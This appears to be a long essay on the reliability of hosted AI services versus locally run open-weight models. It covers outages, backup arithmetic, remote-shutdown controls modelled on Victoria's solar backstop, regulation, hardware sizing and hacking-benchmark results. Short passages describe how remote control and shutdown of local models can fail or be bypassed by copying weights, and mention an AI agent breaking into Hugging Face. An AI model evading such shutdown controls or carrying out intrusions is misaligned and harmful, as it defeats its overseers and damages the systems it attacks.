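The system has been harder to operate than the procedure suggests. *VIC Emergency Backstop* (2025), by Kenneth Chew, an engineer at the distributor AusNet, lists problems from the first year. Some installers left out the meter that measures exports or fitted its sensors backwards, and others configured the inverter wrongly. Products from different manufacturers behaved differently after losing contact, and a software upgrade could introduce new faults. Manufacturers and the distributor sometimes sent customers with a problem back and forth. An operator could not find most of these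 faults by reading the rules, which is a strong argument for the regular tests.

Owners who applied to connect before October 2024 do not have to join, and they keep this exemption if they repair the inverter or replace it under warranty. Victoria therefore began with no remote control over most of the small systems already on its roofs. Its control will grow as old inverters wear out, which will take years.

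### When the link is lost

An offline inverter can't receive remote commands, so Victoria also requires inverters to gradually reduce exports to a preset limit if they stop receiving instructions. That limit is zero for three of the state's distributors, CitiPower, Powercor and United Energy, according to Solar Victoria's *Emergency Backstop webinar Q&As* (2024). Exports return to normal when the connection is restored.

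The household can still use its own solar power and buy electricity from the grid, because the restriction limits only its effect on others. This is milder than the last step in an emergency, when the distributor may switch off the panels entirely, although even then the house keeps its grid supply. In a blackout, however, an ordinary solar inverter shuts down under the island-detection rules unless the owner has installed a battery or other equipment for running the house separately from the grid.

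A house where an internet connection is impractical may still install solar panels, but its exports are permanently capped at a low level. Solar Victoria says the cap is unlikely to exceed 1.5 kilowatts, and Powercor sets it at zero. This gives owners a reason to stay connected, because disconnecting their inverter from the internet to escape the distributor's control would immediately lose them the export income that they would otherwise lose only in a rare emergency.

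The limit must also work on site, so that inverters still apply it if their manufacturer's cloud service fails. One company's outage is then much less likely to leave thousands of systems exporting with nobody in control.

### Remote control as an attack route

A channel that lets a distributor switch off many inverters also lets an intruder do it. Half a million home inverters producing five kilowatts each would supply 2.5 gigawatts, about as much as Spain lost before its grid collapsed. The Spanish grid was already in a poor state that day. A healthy grid might survive such a loss, but an attacker could wait until the grid was weak.

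The danger is greatest where one system controls many inverters. A manufacturer's cloud service may reach inverters in many countries, so breaking into it could be more useful to an attacker than breaking into one distributor's server. Victoria's default to a preset limit when contact is lost gives only partial protection, because the distributor's server can change that limit remotely. An intruder who took over the server could raise the limit and then cut the link.

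In November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working for some owners in the United States and displayed a message that they were not authorized for use there. Deye was in a dispute over sales rights with its American partner, Sol-Ark. Deye attributed the shutdown to an automatic check in the product and denied that anyone had intervened manually. Either way, these owners lost the use of their equipment through a mechanism that neither they nor their grid operator controlled.

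On December 29, 2025, attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and damaged the equipment that connected them to the distributors' control systems, according to CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team. The distributors could no longer monitor or control the farms, but the farms kept generating, which is part of the reason the attack did not cause a blackout.

If equipment stops whenever it loses contact, an attacker can cause an outage just by breaking the link, but if it carries on as normal, breaking the link removes it from control. Victoria's compromise limits both problems by letting the owner keep using the equipment while restricting exports, although a sudden loss of exports across a whole region could still disturb the grid.

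### How far the comparison with AI goes

An organization that runs AI models on its own hardware can also set default limits for when a model loses contact with its overseers. Suppose a central security team monitors a hospital's local model and the link fails. The software could let doctors keep drafting notes but block the model from sending email or operating other systems until the link returns. As in Victoria, someone would have to choose the restriction before the failure, and the local machine would have to enforce it.

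Drills carry over to local AI models just as well. A company that believes it can switch off a model on 500 laptops should try it a few times a year and count how many respond. Chew's list suggests that the first attempts would turn up wrong settings and machines that behave unexpectedly after an update. Recording how often the control server is down would show how much of the year the company is unable to switch the model off.

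Rules for new equipment are easier to introduce than rules for equipment people already own, and a government could likewise regulate new AI models and exempt existing ones. But old inverters eventually fail and their replacements have to comply, whereas model weights do not wear out. A model downloaded in 2025 will be outdated in 2035 but will still do whatever it could do in 2025, so the exempt models would never disappear.

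Someone can also copy a model's weights onto another drive without leaving any record, and disabling the first copy then achieves little. A solar installation, by contrast, is one object at one address, and a distributor that switches it off knows that it is off.

The Victorian default also depends on the grid being the only way for a solar system to harm its neighbours. An export limit works because surplus power has to leave through one metered connection, whereas harm from a model can leave by any route. A user who gets a local model's help in writing malicious software can carry the result away on a memory stick, even if the computer's internet link is cut. Private use and export cannot be clearly separated, because the harm may begin with the private use.

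Finally, licensed installers put in solar panels, an inspector checks the work, and the panels are visible from the street. Even so, DEECA notes that multiple reviews found many inverters with the wrong settings. By contrast, anyone with a suitable computer can install an open-weight model at home in an afternoon, with no connection agreement and nothing for an inspector to see.

The grid's methods therefore suit cases where one party controls the machines, such as an employer with managed laptops, or a developer that keeps the weights encrypted on a customer's hardware under a licence that expires. They are little help when a stranger has downloaded the weights. They also bring the grid's security problem. If one server can disable every local model in a hospital group, an intruder on that server can disable them all during the kind of emergency the group bought them for.

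## Working out which failures a local model protects against

A hospital group that buys local models for emergencies needs to know which emergencies they would help with. A central service can fail its users in at least five ways, and a local model protects against some better than others.

| Failure | What the user experiences | Does a local model cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical outage | Requests return errors, or nobody can log in | Yes, if it does not rely on the same login service, cloud storage or other supplier |
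| Loss of the user's network | The provider is running, but the user can't reach it | Yes, for anyone who can still reach the machine that runs the model |
| Withdrawal | The vendor or a government ends access to the model | Yes against a vendor, if the user already has the weights; no against a government order addressed to the user |
| Refusal of a legitimate request | The service works but blocks this task | Partly, because the provider's filters no longer apply but the model's training may still make it refuse |
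| Retirement or repricing | The vendor removes an old model, limits its use or charges more | Yes, but the owner pays for the hardware and has to change models to get improvements |

Whether a local model helps during a network failure depends on where the break is. If a hospital's internet line fails, a model in the basement can still serve the wards, but a doctor working from home can't reach it. A model on the doctor's own laptop would keep working, though it would probably be weaker.

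A local model also can't supply information stored on somebody else's machines. In November 2026, the tools that let Claude read Microsoft 365 mail and calendars returned errors for more than 24 hours. Anthropic (2026) traced the errors to a fault at Microsoft. A local model reading the same mailboxes would probably have had the same trouble.

A provider can withdraw a model overnight, as Anthropic did when it suspended two of its newest models in June 2026 (IsDown, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Price changes are usually slower. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) describes tightening usage limits and higher prices at Anthropic that spring, when demand exceeded the company's computing power. Anthropic responded by renting data-centre capacity from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice,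 according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic's customers therefore depend partly on a contract between Anthropic and SpaceX.

### The outage of September 3, 2026

The usual protection against an outage is a second provider, but on September 3, 2026, three of the largest providers had trouble during the same few hours.

Claude and xAI's model Grok failed within minutes of each other. Anthropic posted a notice about errors on several Claude models at 13:26 UTC and recorded the end of the problem at 16:16, according to the copy in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that xAI's status page listed 13:30 as the start of Grok's outage. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that it was fixed at 17:05.

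OpenAI followed. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) shows a first notice at 14:58, a mitigation at 15:50 and a final "resolved" notice at 16:55. According to these times, all three companies had an open problem for at least 50 minutes. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google never confirmed a fault.

Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), a running notice from Duke University's IT office, shows how this looked to a customer. The office first confirmed a problem with OpenAI's services, then added that Claude was failing too, so switching from one to the other would not have helped anyone at Duke.

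Nobody has established a common cause. An OpenAI spokesperson blamed a "routing error" that began at about 14:43, according to ITPro, and Anthropic mentioned only an infrastructure issue. Some reports pointed to a failure in Microsoft's cloud, but Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found no such event in Microsoft's public history.

There is some evidence that Claude and Grok failed for the same reason. The two services went down minutes apart. SpaceX attributed Grok's failure to an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologized to unnamed "compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists Anthropic as the user of a SpaceX data centre in that city. However, neither company has confirmed the connection, and Anthropic also rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

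The first two outages may have caused ChatGPT's later failure. When a service stops responding, its users switch to a rival, and software often resends failed requests automatically. Tauschek warns that this extra traffic can overload the remaining service just when people need it as a backup, but leaves open whether this happened on September 3 (*Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, 2026).

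### How much a backup reduces downtime

A backup is only useful if it is working when the main service isn't. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the shares of the year for which the main service and the backup are down, and let $s$ be the share for which a single cause takes down both. The share of the year with neither available is very nearly

$$U = s + (u_1 - s)(u_2 - s)$$

The first term covers shared outages, and the second covers outages that coincide but have separate causes. Multiplying $U$ by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, gives the expected annual downtime in hours.

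The inputs in this table are illustrative. "10% shared" means a tenth of the main provider's outages also take down the backup, so $s$ is 0.05%.

| Arrangement | Main service down | Backup down | Shared outages | Neither available, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 0.5% | – | – | 44 hours |
| Two providers, independent | 0.5% | 0.5% | None | 13 minutes |
| Two providers, some outages shared | 0.5% | 0.5% | 10% | 4.6 hours |
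| Provider with a local reserve | 0.5% | 2% | None | 53 minutes |
| Provider with a local reserve, some outages shared | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 5.1 hours |
| Local model alone | 2% | – | – | 175 hours |

In the third row, for example, the shared outages come to 0.0005 of a year, or 4.4 hours. Outages that overlap by coincidence add 0.0045 × 0.0045 of a year, or about 11 minutes. Nearly all of the remaining downtime comes from shared causes, even though they account for only a tenth of each provider's outages.

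The local reserve in this example is down four times as often as a second provider would be, but it is still the better backup if it shares no outages with the first provider and the two providers share more than about 1.5% of theirs.

The reserve loses this advantage if it shares outages with the main service. A flood, for example, might cut a building's internet line and ruin the server in its basement, leaving staff with neither service. In the fifth row, halving the reserve's own downtime would save about 24 minutes a year, while removing the shared causes would save more than four hours. A buyer with a limited budget should therefore probably separate the reserve from the main service before buying more reliable hardware.

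The last row shows that, with these inputs, an organization that replaced the central service entirely with its own server would have four times as much downtime as before.

### Checking the inputs against real records

Claude's recent downtime is close to the 0.5% in the example. On August 26, 2026, Anthropic reported 99.46% uptime for its API over the previous 90 days, or 0.54% downtime. Anthropic's June figures were worse, at 99.17% for the API and 98.82% for the claude.ai website. A year at the website's June rate would mean 103 hours of downtime.

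OpenAI has done better. Notebookcheck found uptime of 99.94% for OpenAI's APIs and 99.64% for ChatGPT in early September. OpenAI reported 99.99% for the APIs from December 2025 to March 2026, equivalent to about 53 minutes of downtime a year. That matches the combined figure for the central service and local reserve in the fourth row, so a reserve would add little protection against outages for a customer whose provider kept up this record.

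The companies calculate these percentages themselves, averaging over all models and types of customer. The percentages also don't show when the outages happened. September's fell during the American working morning, when an hour without the service disrupts an office far more than it would at night.

Past failure rates may also be a poor guide to next year's. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* (2026) summarizes an analysis of user complaints about four major AI apps. The number of days when a service received more than ten times its usual complaints rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

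The 10% for shared outages is much harder to check because no one publishes such a figure, but these outages do occur. Tauschek describes a fault at Google Cloud in June 2025 that also disabled several services at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. The Cloudflare services failed because one of them stored data with an outside supplier that failed at the same time. In October 2025 a fault in one region of Amazon's cloud disrupted ChatGPT, Slack and Snapchat.

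The September 3 outage is a good reason to doubt that the three AI providers fail independently, but we can't use it to estimate what share of outages they have in common. If each is down 0.5% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three should be down together for only about four seconds a year. But many of the incidents on status pages are partial, so incidents take up far more of the year than the downtime figures suggest. Anthropic's page listed incidents on 10 of the 15 days up to August 26, and some of those incidents affected only one or two models. With so many small faults, an occasional overlap is less surprising.

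The 2% for the local reserve is a guess. It amounts to about seven days a year, the time an owner would lose if one essential part broke and the replacement took a week to arrive.

### Hugging Face and the refused logs

Status pages don't show refusals, since a service that blocks a request is still running. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this problem in July 2026 after an AI agent broke into part of its systems. The company describes the incident in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

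The security team wanted AI models to work through a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. It first sent the log to leading models through commercial APIs. These requests contained large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. According to Hugging Face, the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own infrastructure. Agents built on the model reconstructed the timeline, worked out which passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separated the real damage from decoys. This took hours, and Hugging Face estimates that such work usually takes days. The log referred to stolen credentials, and analysing it locally also kept them inside the company.

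Hugging Face makes money from open models, so it has an interest in telling this story. It didn't name the providers that blocked it or say whether it had asked any of them for an exemption. Its basic claim is still believable, because a filter that detects attack commands will flag them in an investigator's files as well as in a criminal's. The company also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

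A second closed service might not have helped. Hugging Face tried more than one model, and different providers' filters screen for much the same material, so providers are likely to refuse the same requests even when they don't go down at the same time. An open-weight model run by a cloud company might have processed the logs, depending on that company's filters, but the credentials would have left Hugging Face's control.

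Hugging Face advises others to choose and test a capable local model before an incident. Preparation matters because GLM-5.2 is very large, with 744 billion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights), according to Forkast. Hugging Face already had the machines and specialists to run it, but a small firm would struggle to buy and set up suitable servers during an attack.

The attacker may also have reached the machines used for the analysis. Hugging Face had to rebuild some of its own machines after the intrusion. A local model meant for such emergencies should therefore run on equipment separate from the systems it will investigate, or the attack could make the model unusable too.

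The attacker also used AI. Hugging Face did not at first know which model was behind the intrusion, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later disclosed that its own models were involved. One successful investigation isn't enough to show whether publishing weights helps defenders more than attackers overall.

### How local models fail

An organization that runs its own model has to deal with failures that a provider would otherwise handle. Many local models run in a single room, where a fire, a burst pipe or a broken air conditioner can shut the model down. Large providers can spread their work over many sites, but they don't always do so. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that a problem at a single data centre in Memphis took Grok down for three and a half hours.

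Power is a similar problem. The Iberian data centres that stayed on through the 2025 blackout had batteries and stored fuel, but an office server may have only enough battery to shut down safely. In a blackout, its users could be better off with a central service, which they might still reach from a phone while the mobile network lasts. A charged laptop with its own model would work for a few hours without mains power or a mobile network.

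Repairs also take people. On September 3 Anthropic identified the cause of its errors within 15 minutes of its first notice, but deployed the fix only at 16:06, almost two and a half hours later, even though it had engineers on duty and a strong reason to hurry. A clinic that relies on a part-time technician could wait until Monday for someone to look at the server, and longer for a repair if the fault is in unfamiliar AI software.

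A local model may also fail when demand surges. If a hospital sizes its server for 20 users and 300 try to use it during an outage, requests will queue until the service is nearly useless. The hospital could avoid this by deciding in advance who gets access, much as the operator of an islanded grid decides which customers to disconnect.

### Identical copies with the same flaw

Running a separate copy of a model on each of a thousand laptops protects against accidents that strike one machine at a time, such as theft or a failed disk, but not against a flaw in the weights or in the software that runs them, because every copy has it. If a particular kind of document makes the model crash or misread a drug dose, it will do so on every laptop that opens such a document.

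Placing the copies far apart does not help either. In November 2025, Cloudflare's systems sent an oversized file to machines across its worldwide network, and the software that handled traffic failed when it read the file. Tauschek notes that global distribution gave little protection because the fault had spread across the network too. The rooftop inverters in Spain had a similar weakness, because many of them disconnected in response to the same high voltage.

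A central service also has this weakness, because all its users depend on the same model and a bad update can reach them all at once. The main difference is that a provider can fix a fault for every customer immediately by correcting its own machines, while the owners of local copies each have to install the correction. But those owners can also delay a bad update. An organization that installs each new version on a few machines first, and keeps the old one on the rest for a week, has a good chance of noticing a fault before it spreads.

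Using different models for the central service and the local reserve would reduce the shared weakness further, but would require more testing and maintenance. If the models come from different developers, a flaw in one is less likely to appear in the other. They may still fail in similar ways, since developers often train on much of the same public text.

### What European financial regulators require

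Financial regulators have dealt with dependence on technology suppliers for longer than most. The EU has put its rules into one law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. These firms must manage their technology risks, report serious incidents, test their resilience and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. If a supplier's service supports a critical or important function, the firm also needs an exit strategy, including an alternative and a plan for moving to it.

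DORA doesn't require the alternative to be a local model. A bank could name a second provider, its own server or a return to manual work, as long as the plan is realistic. After September 3, a bank whose plan is to switch from Claude to ChatGPT should at least check which suppliers the two have in common.

The law also lets EU authorities supervise the most important suppliers directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities used firms' registers to identify these suppliers. In November 2025 the authorities named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

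This may change. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The criteria include a supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in essential activities and how easily firms could replace it. The authorities can demand information from designated suppliers, inspect them and issue recommendations, and the suppliers can face financial penalties in some circumstances.

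The banks would still be responsible for continuity under this kind of supervision. Business Quarter notes that they also have to consider the model developer when they buy AI through another software company. A bank might find that all five of its software suppliers send their requests to the same model.

Incident figures suggest that suppliers cause many failures but not most of them. The first annual report under DORA attributes a third of technology failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). The European Central Bank puts the share at around one in five for cyber incidents at euro area banks (EconoTimes, 2026, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*). Most of the rest presumably began inside the firms. Moving a model in-house removes one supplier but adds to the systems that the firm itself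 can break.

Local models could also make it harder for regulators to see what banks have in common. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) summarizes European Central Bank research that found firms using the same AI can face the same risks, even if one uses it to score loans and another to detect fraud. If a hundred banks download the same open-weight model and run it themselves, a provider's outage no longer affects them all, but they still share the model's errors. A free download may not appear in a register of supplier contracts, so regulators would have to ask the banks which models they run.

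## Checking what a local model can do and what it needs to run

A bank or clinic that wants its own model needs one that fits on its hardware and is good enough for the work. It can check the fit with a minute of arithmetic, but quality is harder to judge because open-weight models score about as well as the best closed ones on some tests and far worse on others.

### Estimating memory

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory, such as the memory on a graphics card. The amount needed is roughly

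$$M = \frac{P \times b}{8} + W$$

- $M$ is the memory in gigabytes (GB).
- $P$ is the number of parameters, in billions.
- $b$ is the number of bits that store each parameter. Dividing by eight turns bits into bytes.
- $W$ is working space, also in gigabytes.

At 4 bits each, 30 billion parameters take up 30 × 4 / 8 = 15 GB. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to analyse its attack logs, has 744 billion parameters and needs 372 GB. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

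| Weights only | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| GLM-5.2 (744 billion) | 1,488 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

Working space depends on how much text the model is handling. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the computer stores intermediate results for each one. Suppose a model has 15 GB of weights and 48 layers, and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at 16 bits each. That is about 0.2 megabytes per token, so a 32,000-token document, or roughly 24,000 English words, needs about 6.3 GB. The weights and one such document would fit on a gaming card with 32 GB of memory. Twenty users, each with their own document of that length, would need 126 GB of working space in addition to the weights.

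Speed is limited by how fast the chip can read from memory, because it has to read every weight it uses to produce a token. If memory delivers 500 GB per second, a model that uses all 15 GB of its weights for each token can't exceed about 33 tokens per second. Many recent models raise this limit with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the weights for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters but uses 3 billion for each token, which raises the limit to about 330 tokens per second at 4 bits per parameter. *Local Models Within Reach* (2026), by a developer who builds data-access software for AI agents, argues that the number of parameters in use matters more than the total. This is true for speed, but all 35 billion parameters still have to fit in memory, which takes 17.5 GB at 4 bits.

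### Storing weights at lower precision

Quantization means storing the weights with fewer bits by rounding them. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, while 4 bits can represent only 16. To reduce the rounding error, the software divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own step size. If the step is 0.05, a weight of 0.137 is rounded to three steps, or 0.15. Storing a 16-bit step size for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" model with 30 billion parameters needs about 17 GB instead of 15.

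The rounding errors can make answers worse. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used an 8-bit version of the model because Z.ai seems to serve that version to users. To check that quantization had not significantly reduced the model's performance, CAISI reran two tests for which Z.ai had published results and got the same results.

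This is reassuring about 8-bit versions but not 4-bit ones, where the rounding is 16 times coarser. An owner who compresses GLM-5.2 from 744 GB to 372 GB is running a version that CAISI did not test, and should try it on real work before relying on it.

### Conflicting counts for GLM-5.3

Published parameter counts are not always reliable. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026. But noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2" and that all its gains came from further training. Further training changes the values of the weights but normally not their number, so GLM-5.2's count of 744 billion is more likely.

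The difference affects how many computers a buyer would need. At 4 bits, 320 billion parameters would fit across two computers with 128 GB each, while 744 billion would nearly fill three and leave almost no working space. The download size is a good way to check the parameter count, since 744 billion parameters at 8 bits should make a file of about 744 GB.

### From laptops to server rooms

Laptops and server rooms both count as local, but they can run very different models. A good laptop can hold a model with about 30 billion parameters. *The Hardware Stood Still*, a newsletter article about local AI, puts the limit for a single consumer machine at 128 GB and describes enthusiasts trying to link several machines to run larger models.

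CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, including Nvidia's H200. Each H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the model's 8-bit weights alone fill more than five of them. In practice, running the model takes a server with eight H200s, plus power and cooling. Kimi K3 would need two such servers even with 4-bit weights.

A government could plausibly learn who owns the hardware to run Kimi K3, but not who runs a small model at home. Fewer suppliers sell data-centre chips than laptops, and the United States restricts the chips' export. People also buy laptops with a lot of memory for video editing and programming, so a sale doesn't show that the buyer plans to run AI models. Someone can rent data-centre chips instead of buying them, but the cloud company has a record of the account.

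### The lag on hacking tests

Government institutes have tested open-weight models most closely on hacking. The gap of four to seven months that AISI reported in July 2026 comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight usually require an expert with at least ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February.

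The other test is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this result weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. Earlier open-weight models, released between January and September 2025, had trailed by six to ten months.

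A run of 100 million tokens on this network cost about $85 with either Claude model and $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on short tasks that both always solved.

These are the prices of central services, and a local owner pays for hardware instead. At $46 a run, a $100,000 server would have to do more than 2,000 runs of this size to recover its purchase price, not counting electricity and staff. Continuity is therefore usually a better reason to buy a server than saving money.

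Newer models have done better, though the lag has changed little. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same network on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. On a separate test of 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so in 20 cases on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found clear progress over GLM-5.2, but no verified solutions on a harder set of challenges.

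Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that in September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The research group Epoch AI combines several hacking tests into one index. Barry reports in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models on that index.

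In the latest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, although neither completed the hardest. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June, while Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. The lag for local users was therefore about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cost at about $42 per successful run.

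A shorter lag helps a buyer who needs a strong reserve, but it gives defenders less time to fix software before attackers can download a model that finds the flaws.

### Overall ability and the choice of test

Most buyers care more about office work than hacking. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

CAISI reached this result by estimating every task's difficulty and every model's ability together, based on which models solved which tasks. A model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. For example, if the weaker model has a 50% chance, the stronger one has about a 91% chance.

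A single figure for the lag hides large differences between tests, as some of CAISI's scores show (all are percentages).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing bugs in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
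| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Exploiting flaws in browser software (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Every model scores close to the maximum on the first two tests, so those tests can no longer reveal much difference between models. PortBench is harder, and CAISI keeps it private, so developers can't train on its answers. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

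*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests. Open-weight models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones. A buyer who reads only the published scores will probably expect too much of an open model.

Still, GLM-5.3 has done well on at least one independent test, FrontierSWE, which uses difficult software projects. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 came second to Claude Fable 5 and that GLM-5.2 came fifth.

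Epoch AI also has a general index of ability, on which open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It averages eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have been gaining 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points take about seven months. The four-month and seven-month figures can differ because the best closed models improve in jumps, so comparing lags requires knowing whether they measure time or ability.

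### Models that fit on one graphics card

All of these lags are for models that need a server room. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on one top gaming graphics card, which costs under $2,500, matched the best models from six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its findings up to October 2026 and has no newer estimate for consumer cards.

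Epoch's scores allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of the 35-billion-parameter model described above, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144.6 in March 2025, so the smaller model was about 11 months behind. This comparison uses only one small model, the scores have a wide margin of error, and the hosted version may run at a higher precision than a gaming card can hold. Even so, it suggests that laptop users are still about a year behind.

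The level of ability models had a year ago may be enough for drafting letters. *Local Models Within Reach* reports that models of this size can now work through several steps of reasoning and use other software reliably, neither of which they did well eight months earlier. This is the experience of one developer whose company benefits from local AI, but anyone can easily check it by giving a model running on a laptop a few dozen tasks from last month's work.

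### The argument that large models lose their lead

The lag would matter less if extra spending on models bought less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will happen. They start from a measured relationship between the computation used in training, $C$, and the model's loss, $L$, which is its average error in predicting the next token:

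$$L = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

No amount of computation brings the loss below 1.7. Ten times as much computation reduces the gap between the loss and 1.7 by only about 30%.

Now suppose two developers each start with a $1,000 model. One always spends $1,000, and the other spends about 3.6 times more each year. Both benefit from chips that do 1.4 times as much per dollar each year, and from algorithms that make computation 2.8 times as effective. With $C_0$ as the starting amount of computation, the difference in loss after $t$ years is

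$$\Delta(t) = 1070\,C_0^{-0.155}\left[(1.4 \times 2.8)^{-0.155t} - (1.4 \times 2.8 \times 3.6)^{-0.155t}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the small developer's remaining error, and the second is the large developer's. The large developer's error shrinks much faster at first, so the gap grows. The gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, because by then the large developer has little error left to remove while the small one is still improving. After ten years the gap is about 0.09, although the large developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much. After twenty years it is about 0.01.

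People who only run models should catch up even faster. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the size of model a fixed budget can run grows ninefold each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which shares authors with their paper, found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

The 2026 results do not show the predicted convergence. Open-weight models fell slightly further behind overall, their lag on hacking narrowed and then held steady, and the models that fit on a gaming card seem no closer to the best models than before. The best models are also improving faster. According to Epoch AI, they gained 14 points per year after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, compared with 6 points per year for models without this ability.

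Gundlach and colleagues anticipated this possibility. Their equation describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and they were unsure whether it would apply to models that learn from their own attempts at tasks, as reasoning models do. They also pointed out that a small advantage can decide a contest between opponents, which may be why the gap in hacking is still so visible.

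In their own data, cheap models were catching up with the best when they compared models of similar price. The comparison by number of parameters was inconclusive, with the gap apparently steady or growing. This second comparison is closer to a laptop owner's situation, because a laptop's memory limits how many parameters a model can have.

The argument works better for tasks with a ceiling. GLM-5.2 already matches much stronger models on school mathematics, because there is almost nothing left to gain. Similarly, a local model that writes clear notes from a doctor's dictation will keep doing it well however much the best models improve. Defending against attackers who use newer models has no such ceiling.

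### How much use is local

Open-weight models are popular, but much of their use is centralized. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs such models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. All of those tokens pass through a provider's machines, so the figure doesn't measure how many people run models themselves.

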